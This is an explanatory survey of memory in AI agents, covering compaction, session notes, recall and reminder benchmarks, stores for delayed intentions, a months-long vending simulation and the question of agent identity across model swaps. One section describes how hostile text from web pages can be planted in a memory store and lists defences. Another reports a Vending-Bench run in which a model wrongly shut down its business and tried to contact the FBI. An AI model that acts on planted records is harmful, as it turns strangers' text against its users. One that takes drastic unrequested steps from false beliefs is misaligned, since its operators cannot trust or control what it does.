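A memory's recency score shrinks by a fixed proportion for every simulated hour since the character last retrieved it. A language model rates the memory's importance when it is stored, giving breakfast a low score and a divorce a high one. Relevance measures how close the memory's embedding is to the embedding of the current situation.

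Suppose a character deciding what to do on the way to lunch remembers eating toast 2 hours ago and promising 72 hours ago to post a form. If the recency score falls by 0.5% an hour, it is $0.995^2 = 0.99$ for the toast and $0.995^{72} = 0.70$ for the promise. The other scores here are invented, and the example omits the original system's final step, which rescaled each component to run from 0 to 1.

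| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate toast | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| Promised to post the form | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.20 |

The promise enters the context window first, although it is three days old. The score doesn't measure whether a memory is still true, so after the character has posted the form, the promise would score almost as highly as before. The model would avoid posting the form again only if the search also returned a record of the first posting and the model connected that record to the promise.

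### Files, compaction and session notes

Anthropic has described in detail how its agents keep records, but these accounts include few measurements of how much each method helps.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads one file of standing instructions at the start of every session. It searches for other files when it needs them, using names, folders and dates to judge which to open. This keeps its context window fairly empty, but searching takes time, and an agent can fill the window with searches that find nothing useful. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can also write files, and the developer controls where to keep them.

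A long session can still fill the window. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, and in Claude Code it works as follows:

1. The harness passes the history to the model when the window is nearly full.
2. The model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and details of the work, and drops repetitive output.
3. The harness opens a new window with the summary and the five files the agent used most recently.

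A lighter method drops only the old results of tool calls. Anthropic recommends this for results the agent can fetch again, and its version keeps a note that the call took place. An agent that read a long web page an hour ago would lose the text but still have a record of reading it. It can recover the same text only if the page hasn't changed.

Work that takes days also has to pass from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. In Anthropic's early design, one agent broke a product description into a list of tasks. Another then built the features one at a time and left files for the next session.

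A harness can also keep a complete log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a log that is stored outside both the context window and the harness and is never overwritten. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The model can reread any part of the log, such as the events just before a mistake.

### A physics program built over several days

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a project in which these records had to last for days. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. The program also had to compute how its predictions change when its inputs do, which makes fitting theories to data much faster. Mishra-Sharma knew the field only in outline and couldn't have written the program himself in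 a reasonable time.

One stage of such a program feeds the next, so a small early error can spoil everything after it. He therefore used mainly a single agent working in sequence, with four kinds of record:

- An instruction file held the goals and design decisions, including a target of 0.1% agreement with CLASS, an established solver. The harness kept this file in the context window, and the agent could edit it.
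- A progress file held the current status, finished tasks, accuracy figures and failed attempts.
- A set of tests compared the program's output with that of CLASS.
- A version-control system kept the history of the code, so that the agent could go back if something broke.

According to Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier account of the project, the agent had to be restarted several times. The account recommends that the agent start a new session by reading the current status and next steps in the progress file, before it writes any code. The agent then picks a task, works on it, runs the tests, saves the code and updates the file.

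Both accounts stress the value of recording failures. One sample entry records that the numerical method Tsit5 failed on a set of equations because they were too "stiff", and that the agent had switched to another method. Without the entry, a later session might spend hours trying Tsit5 again. Because the entry includes the reason, a later session could also see that Tsit5 might be worth retrying if the equations changed.

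Notes did not always keep the agent working. Mishra-Sharma observes that current models sometimes stop partway through a long task without good reason. He suggests a loop in which the harness prompts the agent to check whether it has finished and to continue if it hasn't, up to a set number of times.

After a few days the program agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its outputs, but it wasn't accurate enough in every situation for other scientists to rely on. For a while the agent had tested it at only one setting of the inputs, so a note that all tests had passed would have been true but not very informative. The agent also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

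The project shows that an agent with records like these can keep making progress across interruptions. It doesn't show how much the progress file contributed, because nobody ran the project without one. The tests may have mattered as much, since an agent that had lost all its notes could still have run them to find out what was wrong.

### How well stores help models recall

Khan and Lipizzi measured recall more directly by testing four models from the GPT-5 family on a six-turn task about a trip. They restricted the context window so that five facts dropped out before the model needed them.

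| Method | Facts recalled, out of five |
|---|---|
| No store | 0 |
| Store | 3.6–4.8 |
| Store that rejects duplicates | 4.8–5.0 |
| Repeating every fact in each reply | 5 |

The ordinary store contained every fact that agents using it missed. The agents had saved up to 17 items but searched only once per run, and the search returned only eight, some of them duplicates. When the harness compared each new item with the store before saving it, 18 of 20 runs were perfect.

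Repeating every fact worked even better, but it makes each reply longer and more expensive. In a longer version of the task, the store that rejected duplicates had become cheaper than repetition on every model by turn 25. A person with only five things to remember might also do better repeating them than starting a filing system.

The scores are high partly because the task is easy once the facts are in the context window. The zero in the first row also reflects the small window Khan and Lipizzi imposed, so it doesn't indicate how often an agent with an ordinary window forgets.

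Agents also consult a store less often if it is slow. Suppose memory may take up a share $\beta$ of the total time, each step of reasoning takes $r$ seconds and each search takes $c$ seconds. The number of searches the agent can afford per step is then

$$f = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}$$

An agent that takes one-second steps and spends 10% of its time on memory can make about 0.36 searches per step, or one every three steps, if it uses a remote store that takes 0.312 seconds per search. If the store and an embedding model are on the same machine, it can make about 950 searches per step. In an experiment with a fixed time allowance for memory, agents needlessly repeated none of 12 actions with the fast store and 7.2 on average with a delay of 0.11 seconds. This was largely because the allowance was too short for even one search at that delay. A user who doesn't mind waiting could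 allow more time.

*The components of agent memory*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports broader tests of newer models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on it, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on database questions from CL-Bench, a test of learning from one task to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it, so Sonnet with memory did much better than Opus without it. The gain doesn't measure recall alone, because the test also rewards working out general rules from past mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own models.

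In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. As the number of past sessions it reviewed increased from 2 to 128, its success rate on 25 questions rose from 13% to 48%. Combining the wiki with search tools raised the overall score from 54% to 61%. With only 25 questions, each one is worth four percentage points in a single run.

Memory tests can also measure the wrong thing. The mem-agent developers wrote 57 tasks for their own system, 11 of which tested whether a model could update a file. In these tasks, the model saved a fact in one run and looked for it in another, and OpenAI's o3 judged the final reply. Claude Opus 4.1 failed all 11, though it was by far the best at noticing when to ask the user for clarification. The developers suspect their editing tool, which requires the model to supply the old text as well as the new. A failure could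 therefore come from writing, reading or the tool.

### A second agent that decides when to remind

All these tests ask the model a question, which gives it a reason to look for the answer. An agent in the middle of a task often has no such prompt. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read a requirement early and later break it while fixing something else, or that retry a command they have already seen fail. The information may still be in the context window but no longer affect what the agent does. The paper calls this behavioural state decay.

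Their remedy, which they published in July 2026, is a separate memory agent that watches the acting agent. It keeps a bank with three parts: private notes on progress, facts about the task, and a record of what the acting agent has tried and with what result. At each step in the main tests, it does the following:

1. It reads the task, the last eight messages and the bank.
2. It adds, corrects or deletes entries.
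3. It either writes a short reminder or stays silent.
4. If it writes one, the harness adds the reminder to the acting agent's next call only.

The acting agent is unchanged and never sees the memory agent's private notes. In one test, the acting agent was handling airline customers' requests when a customer claimed to have Gold status, although the records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, it paid compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a timely reminder to rely on verified records. The memory agent runs on a fixed schedule and looks for anything worth mentioning, whereas some other memory stores are built specifically for pending intentions.

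Wu and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent throughout.

| Tasks | Acting model | Without memory agent | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
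| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet's gains are substantial, but it was getting help from a stronger model. When Opus helped Opus, it solved two more tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench. Some of Sonnet's improvement may therefore come from a more capable model checking its work rather than from memory.

Other versions of the system let us examine this. The next table converts the percentages for Sonnet on τ²-Bench into numbers of successful conversations. Mem0 is a general-purpose memory store that returns the ten best matches from a search.

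| Version | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecom (114) | All (278) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 34 | 56 | 63 | 153 |
| Full memory agent | 39 | 65 | 66 | 170 |
| Whole bank visible at every step | 37 | 60 | 66 | 163 |
| Reminder at every step | 36 | 67 | 68 | 171 |
| Reminders without a bank | 31 | 62 | 76 | 169 |
| Mem0 | 34 | 68 | 67 | 169 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best, because the full version, which uses them, has the highest average success rate across the three kinds of task. That average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 114 tasks of each other kind. In total successes across all tasks, four of the versions are within two conversations of one another, and the version with a reminder at every step is slightly ahead. The full version's own total also differs by two between the main results, which imply 172 successes, and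 this comparison, which gives 170.

The table is better evidence that some kind of help is useful than that the memory agent must stay silent at the right times. A memory agent with no bank, which could see only the last few messages, did nearly as well overall as the full version. But it did worse than no help on the airline tasks, where rules and records from earlier in the conversation matter a great deal. Showing the whole bank at every step helped least overall, perhaps because the acting agent still had to pick out what mattered.

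The memory agent's reminders sometimes did harm by presenting a guess too confidently or raising an unnecessary worry that led to extra checking. The agent also adds a call to an expensive model at every step, so Wu and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to do the job. This model slightly lowered the acting agent's score on a set of practice tasks before training, but raised it afterwards. On Terminal-Bench, which was not part of the training, the trained model raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

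### Lost details and outdated notes

Compaction can discard details that turn out to matter. Anthropic's engineers say it is hard to predict which details later steps will need, so they advise developers to start with summaries that keep too much and then cut them back. A user might mention at the start of a long project that one file must not change. A summary written while the agent is working on other files might omit this instruction, and the agent would have no reason to ask about it in a later session.

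An agent can recover details that a summary left out if it has a complete log outside the context window. But it has to suspect that something is missing and search for it, and it may never do so if the summary reads smoothly.

Keeping more notes has its own problems. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on *The components of agent memory*, describes how two models kept notes while playing the video game Pokémon Red. A player progresses by defeating leaders and collecting badges. After about 10,000 steps, their records looked like this:

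| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | nearly 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | about 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often made a new file for each battle, object or character in the game. As the game changed, the notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move. Fable 5 mainly wrote down information that the screen would not show later, such as strategies it had tested.

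Fable 5 is also a much newer model, so it might have won more badges whatever notes it kept. But the 17 steps show that record-keeping can take time from the task. Anthropic's explanation also makes sense for people, who have little reason to write down how much money is in their purse if they can open it and count.

Harnesses can go out of date too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as its context window filled up, so developers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless.

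### False notes and planted records

A false note can do more harm than a missing one. In another Pokémon experiment, Claude had to cross a cave from its western entrance to its eastern exit. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed the building on the eastern side. Each time Claude left the building, it concluded that it was already past the cave. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

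The researchers then had Claude review the same notes between sessions, a process that Anthropic calls "dreaming". Claude compared the notes with the word-for-word log and corrected the mistake, which playing the game had not led it to do. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single case, but because the two attempts used the same notes except for the correction, it is fairly convincing evidence that one false entry can mislead an agent repeatedly.

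Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature that does this kind of review for developers, who can let it change the store automatically or approve the changes first. The feature can read up to 100 past sessions and builds a new store without altering the old one, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. This kind of review can find a mistake in copying or interpretation if the log is right. If the log contains the same mistake, for example because a user gave the wrong date, comparing the store with the log will only seem to confirm it.

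An outsider might also plant a false record, since agents read web pages, messages and documents that strangers have written. *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to the service, notes that harmful text from such a source could end up in a memory store, where later sessions would trust it. The agent might then act on the text long after the original page was gone.

Developers have several partial defences:

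- They can make a store read-only, so that nothing the agent encounters can change it. This suits reference material, but an agent can't learn anything new from a session if all its stores are read-only.
- They can keep every earlier version of a record. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that does this, so that a developer can trace a change and undo it. Someone first has to notice that the record is wrong.
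- They can have a person approve changes. This takes time, and a plausible false entry may get through.
- They can keep passwords and other credentials where the agent's code can't reach them. This limits the damage from a planted record but doesn't stop the agent from believing it.

Storing where each fact came from would also help. The airline agent did better when it relied on the company's records instead of the customer's claim, and it could make the same distinction in a later session if the entry included the source. An entry containing only "Gold member" looks equally reliable whether it came from the database or from the customer.

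## Whether AI agents act on stored intentions at the right time

An AI agent can have an accurate note about a task and still do the task too early, too late or twice. Suppose a user asks it on Monday to post a form once Maria has signed, and she signs on Thursday. The agent has to notice the signature while it is working on something else. In 2026 several research groups began to test directly whether agents act at the right time, partly with methods from psychology.

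### A simulated week of errands

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how people remember delayed intentions. Their version, published in July 2026, takes an agent through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It reads a short scene, such as making breakfast.
2. It may check any of 11 hidden sources of information, such as the clock, email or the status of a delivery.
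3. It picks one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee, to move the day along.
4. It selects any tasks that are due now from a menu, which also lists tasks for later and decoys.

The week has 81 scored tasks. Some are due at a set time, which the agent can't see unless it checks the clock. Others depend on an event, which may appear in the scene or only in a hidden source. Seven tasks come up on one day and are due on a later one. The week also has 11 updates that cancel, alter or reschedule earlier tasks.

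The menu makes the test easier in one way, because an agent that sees "Finish the intake form" on a list doesn't have to remember that it meant to finish it. But the agent still has to work out whether the form is ready.

The main score, Set-F1, penalises both missing a task and choosing one that isn't due:

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of due tasks the agent chose, $FP$ is the number of tasks it chose that were not due, and $FN$ is the number of due tasks it missed. Suppose only a dose of medicine is due at the first step, and the agent chooses it. At the second step a budget note, a call and a message to a manager are due, and it chooses the budget note and an irrelevant errand. Nothing is due at the third step, and it chooses nothing. Its score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 57%. If each step had a menu of ten items and the agent chose them all, it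 would catch all four due tasks but score only 8 / (8 + 26), or 24%.

### What notes and prompts added

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups, with one run for each combination. In one setup, the agent kept a list of pending tasks and rewrote it at every step. In three others, it could receive periodic prompts to check hidden sources, but the prompts didn't reveal whether anything was due. Either the agent decided whether to switch them on, or the harness sent them every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. The remaining setups used a team of three specialist agents, whose proposals went either to a coordinator or to a vote.

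| Setup (July 2026) | Average Set-F1 | False positives, all eight models | Tasks set on an earlier day | Tasks changed by an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| List of pending tasks | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional prompts | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Prompts every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Prompts every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
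| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 17.9% | 38.9% |
| Team, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 16.1% | 23.6% |

The last two columns show how many tasks of each kind the agents did on time. No setup did better than 50% on either.

The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the score of an agent using GPT-5.4, but the tables give it as the average for all eight models with optional prompts. GPT-5.4's best score was 79.1%. Later papers have nonetheless treated 65.1% as the record to beat.

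The results probably overstate the benefit of optional prompts, because nearly three-quarters of their gain over the single agent came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the list of pending tasks scores slightly higher than optional prompts, at 65.0% to 64.1%. One run per combination is too few to tell which is better. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, two of the strongest models, did best with no help, at 78.9% and 75.3%.

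The list is a weak test of external records. It stayed in the context window instead of a separate store and could hold only five tasks. The agent had to identify each task by its menu label, such as "task_7", but the benchmark reshuffles these labels every day. An entry from Monday could therefore point to a different task on Tuesday, unless the agent had added a helpful comment within the limit of about eight words. This may be why agents with a list completed 21 of 56 tasks set on an earlier day, while agents without one completed 25.

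Agents also rarely looked for information they couldn't see. A single agent made about 13 checks a week. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library's notices. The team with a coordinator made about 208 checks a week but caught only 5% of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock. It also missed more than half of the tasks whose cue was in the scene.

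Liu and Gabriel tested all the setups on the same simulated week, so the scores may partly reflect that week's tasks. They did not give this version to people, so their results don't show whether agents are worse at it than humans.

### Knowing where the cello is

An agent might miss a task because it has lost the information or because it doesn't connect the information with what is happening now. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) separates these two failures. In one example, based on the cellist Yo-Yo Ma leaving his cello in a taxi, a user mentions early on that his cello is in the boot, talks about other things, and later says "I've arrived." The model should remind him to take the cello. A matched test uses the same conversation but ends with a direct question about where the cello is.

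GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave more than 90% of the reminders when the conversation contained only the two relevant exchanges, but fewer than 40% when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long. The healthy participants in the Parkinson's study had similar trouble starting plans they could recall.

The user in these conversations never asks for a reminder, so a model that stays silent may not have realised that he wanted one. Zhang and colleagues added a request, along the lines of "give me a heads-up if I forget". On tasks like the cello task, this raised GPT-4.1's success from 57% to 100% in ordinary conversations and from 31% to 81% in conversations of 40,000 tokens. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising that a remark called for later action. But when the user's final message also asked for something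 else, GPT-4.1 gave only 60% of the reminders he had requested. Mittal (2026) reports in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* that models also neglect formatting instructions during demanding tasks.

The researchers also included conversations in which the model should stay silent because the problem had already been solved. In one example, the user had restored a security setting he had turned off earlier. The table covers all the kinds of task they tested, in cases where no one explicitly asked for a reminder.

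| Model (June 2026) | Reminded when needed | Reminded when needed, with another request in the same message | Stayed silent when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

The newer model almost never missed a needed reminder, but it gave an unnecessary one more than half the time. A test that counted only missed reminders would have made the problem look nearly solved. Extra reminders are less harmful than losing something valuable, but a user who gets many of them may stop reading them.

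Solving a hard problem between the remark and its trigger also seemed to interfere with reminders. Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen model a competition maths problem to solve in that interval. It gave about 76% of the reminders after short solutions and 40% after the longest. Among solutions of similar length, it gave 47% when it had solved the problem and 38% when it had not. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of how much spare capacity the model has. Failed solutions may also fill the context window with more confusing text, which could also reduce reminders.

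### Why searching for memories can fail

Most ordinary memory stores lowered scores in these tests. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% across all of Zhang and colleagues' tasks with the conversation alone, but between 41% and 53% with three stores that search by similarity of meaning. The search often missed the remark about the cello because it has little in common with "I've arrived". The exception was a store that kept important facts permanently in the context window, so that no search was needed. With that store, GPT-4.1 scored 62.3%.

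Zhao and Wu found the same pattern on PM-Bench in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (September 2026). DeepSeek-Chat scored 67.7% without a store and between 46.5% and 58.3% with each of six general-purpose stores. Outdated notes caused some of the drop, because similarity search doesn't check whether a note is still valid.

### Stores built for intentions

Zhao and Wu therefore built a store that holds only intentions. Each record has a trigger, an action and a status, which is pending, done or cancelled. For the form, a record might read "Maria signs; post the form; pending". At every step the harness and the model do four things:

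1. *Form.* The model turns any new commitments into records.
2. *Revise.* If the user has changed a plan, the model proposes a change to the trigger, action or status, and the harness makes it. If Tom will sign instead of Maria, only the trigger changes.
3. *Filter.* The harness sets aside records that can't be due yet, such as those for another day. It keeps any that depend on a source the agent hasn't checked.
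4. *Decide.* The model asks for any checks it needs and chooses the due tasks, and the harness marks them as done.

Bei and colleagues described a second design, PRO-MEMORY, later in 2026. It records a goal without fixing the action, because the best action may depend on what happens in the meantime. It also links each goal to the messages behind it. When a user reschedules something, PRO-MEMORY keeps the original request and adds the new message, whereas Zhao and Wu's store overwrites the trigger. At each step the model decides whether to act, wait, look for a missing fact, or drop the goal because someone has met it or withdrawn it. In one example, after a call to an insurance desk was cancelled, PRO-MEMORY correctly stayed silent at the scheduled time, while an agent with a general-purpose store proposed the call.

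Both designs greatly improved scores on PM-Bench. The last column shows whether the agent received feedback on its performance during the test.

| Store | Model | Without store | With store | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wu's, September 2026 | DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% | No |
| Zhao and Wu's, September 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% | No |
| Zhao and Wu's, September 2026 | Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% | No |
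| PRO-MEMORY, later in 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 76.0% | Yes |
| PRO-MEMORY, later in 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 73.2% | Yes |
| PRO-MEMORY, later in 2026 | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 70.1% | No |
| PRO-MEMORY, later in 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 76.2% | No |

With Zhao and Wu's store, DeepSeek-Chat did all seven tasks set on an earlier day and missed two of the nine changed by an update. Without the store, it missed four of the seven and five of the nine. A lasting record should help most with tasks like these, but the test included very few of them.

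Zhao and Wu claim that their store lets small models beat the best published system for large ones, but they compare against 65.1%, an average that includes several weak models. Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone-sized device, scores above that average, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 79.1%. With the store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9%, which beats GPT-5.4 by a smaller margin than the paper suggests. It took 16 minutes to complete the week, compared with just over one minute without the store. Zhao and Wu describe the work as unfinished and have not tested how much each of the four steps contributes.

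### What raised PRO-MEMORY's score

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% using feedback that seems to have come from the test itself, and the rival systems received no such feedback. After each simulated day, Bei and colleagues' evaluator reports the agent's successes and errors, which the agent can learn from on the following days. Bei and colleagues used the official PM-Bench week, so Monday's results could have influenced the agent's choices on Tuesday, which also counted towards its score.

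This probably did not give away any answers, because the agent could use only four general checks, such as whether there was good evidence that a trigger had occurred. But it does make the comparison with other systems less fair. In repeated runs with three models, PRO-MEMORY beat its strongest rival on PM-Bench by an average of 3.9 points with feedback and 1.9 without. The improvement over having no store is much larger, and results with GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 show that it doesn't require feedback.

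It is less clear that storing intentions caused the improvement. When Bei and colleagues discarded every pending intention as soon as a new event arrived, Sonnet's score fell by only 2.2 points and Haiku's by 1.9. The model that chose the actions may still have had the user's original instructions in its context window, and the menu listed the tasks at every step. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from checking each proposed action against the evidence. Consistent with this explanation, Haiku's score fell by 8.5 points and its false alarm rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced the messages linked to each goal with the most recent ones.

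With Wu and colleagues' memory agent, which isn't designed specifically for delayed intentions, Sonnet had already reached 72.7% in the same comparison. A test that removed the menu and let old instructions drop out of the context window would better show what a store of intentions adds.

Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments but tested older models. None of these scores measures how well the newest models would do with or without a store.

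### How often to check

To act on a stored intention such as "release the order when the inspection is passed", an agent has to log in to the supplier's website and check whether the order has passed, perhaps many times. Each check can take several steps and cost money. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should divide a limited number of checks among all its intentions.

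Their first method, trained on past weeks, estimates whether a check would improve the agent's next decision. They tested it on 30 newly generated weeks of PM-Bench, so their results depend less on one set of tasks. An agent that made every relevant check used 195 checks a week and scored 82.0%. With the method, it scored the same using 113 checks a week, and 81.9% using 89.

This agent used Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. It may have done so well because Di and colleagues left less to the model, which turns the user's instructions into structured records that ordinary software then verifies and matches to the menu. The amount of checking alone can't explain the result, since Liu and Gabriel's team of agents made slightly more checks and averaged 45.2%. The models and weeks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

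When checks are very scarce, an agent may do better to save some for later. A second method learns to do this from which checks, in hindsight, would have been most useful over a whole week. With a limit of 10 or 21 checks, it scored 1.9 to 2.6 points more than a rule that concentrates checks at the times when tasks are likely to be due. Looking ahead seems to account for little of this gain. In a separate test with 21 checks, a policy trained to save checks scored only 0.4 to 0.8 points more than one trained to consider only the current step. At limits of 31 and 42 checks, the two policies were identical.

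Di and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' memory agent, which scored between 40% and 49% with three models. In Bei and colleagues' tests, the same system scored between 65% and 73% with five other models. The difference in models may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that a rival system's score depends heavily on how researchers adapt it.

### Running a simulated business for months

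PM-Bench lasts 80 steps, but a real project can take thousands. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simulated vending machine over up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Its context window held the last 30,000 tokens, and it could keep information for longer in three memory stores. Each model had five runs. The results date from February 2025, and the models tested are now old.

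Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its best run it kept track of stock and sales and followed the same strategy throughout. Its worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and so failed to stock the machine. It also misremembered the failure condition as ten days without sales, when it was ten days without paying the daily fee. It announced that the business was closed and, when the fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. A note of the delivery date could have prevented the first mistake, but only if the agent had read it before sending someone to fill the machine.

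Sonnet saved a long summary every day, with sales, stock and a comment on whether the day had gone well, but never retrieved any of them. The summaries were therefore useless as external records, like the notebook that John Mills could not remember having. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped Sonnet reason, much as writing things down may help a person think more clearly.

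Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the moment the context window filled up, and concluded that memory limits weren't the cause. Their evidence counts against a sudden collapse at that moment, but it doesn't rule out slower harm, because an agent may not need a fact until long after it has left the window. Some failures also looked more like inactivity than forgetting. For long stretches, o3-mini waited for the next day without ordering or restocking anything.

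An agent can also fail through goal drift, gradually coming to pursue a different goal from the one it was given. Vending-Bench can't measure this well, because an agent loses money whether it abandons its goal or pursues it badly. Sonnet decided to close the business because of false beliefs about the delivery and the rules, rather than because its goal had drifted. An agent with the same goal and correct beliefs would have had no reason to close it.

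*AutoVend* (October 2026), a benchmark, sets a harder version of the task. The agent manages a network of machines that share a warehouse, and must allow for delivery times, expiry dates and the cost of each restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. The program always reorders when its rules require it, but those rules may also have produced better order quantities, so its advantage doesn't show that the language-model agents lost track of their plans.

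## Whether a model with a memory store is one agent over time

An agent that runs a vending machine for 2,000 messages consists of many separate model calls. Saying that it kept or lost its plan assumes that the same agent existed from the first call to the last. The weights stayed the same, but they hold no record of the business, and the text in the context window kept changing. Philosophers and engineers disagree about what the lasting agent is, or whether there is one.

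### What the agent could be

Suppose that on Monday a user asks a model to post a form once Maria has signed it. The model writes the request to a file, and the session ends. On Thursday a new session opens, and the harness puts the file in the model's context window.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what the user is dealing with in such a case. Chalmers, who with Clark invented Otto and his notebook, argues that it is a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the four main candidates he considers:

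- The *model* is the architecture and weights. It serves many users at once, behaves very differently with each, and does not change when one of them mentions Maria.
- A *physical instance* is particular hardware running the model. A provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor can handle several conversations at once.
- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever hardware.
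- A *thread* is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Chalmers prefers this candidate, because a service may switch models halfway through a conversation.

All four are easiest to apply to a single conversation. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a candidate for agents that last longer. They define the lasting part of an agent at time $t$ as

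$$\mathcal{P}_t = (I_t, M_t, B_t)$$

where $I$ is a record of its identity, $M$ is its memory and unfinished work, and $B$ is its "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the computer are replaceable. Zhao and Zhao accept that a model and its harness produce the agent's behaviour today, but deny that this settles what must stay the same for it to be the same agent next month.

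The table extends these views to memory stores, which the philosophers mostly don't discuss. In the last column, "the agent" means everything that produces the agent's behaviour.

| Case | Model | Virtual instance | Thread | Identity, memory and body | Model, store and harness together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, same model and store | Same agent | New agent | Same, if the store passes on enough context | Same agent | Same agent |
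| Same store, new model | New agent | New agent | Same, if the store passes on enough context | Same agent | New agent, on a strict reading |
| One model, two separate stores | One agent | Two agents | Two agents | Two agents | Two agents |

### The same store with a new model

Zhao and Zhao tested their proposal with a system called Enoch. They moved one of its agents from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, which replaced both the model and the harness. The agent kept its identity file, memory, code and the identifiers of its old tasks. In a separate study, tasks passed from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. After a trial run, all five supervised round trips worked on the first attempt.

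These tests show that an agent's records can survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and their definition of continuity doesn't require it to. It depends instead on the history of the records and on who has the authority to continue them. Authority matters because anyone can copy a folder. If two computers each run a copy of the assistant's store, both might post the form, much as Otto and his twin might both act on an entry in their shared notebook. Enoch therefore blocks the old copy before starting the new one. This works only if both copies obey the block, so it can't stop a stolen copy that has working passwords.

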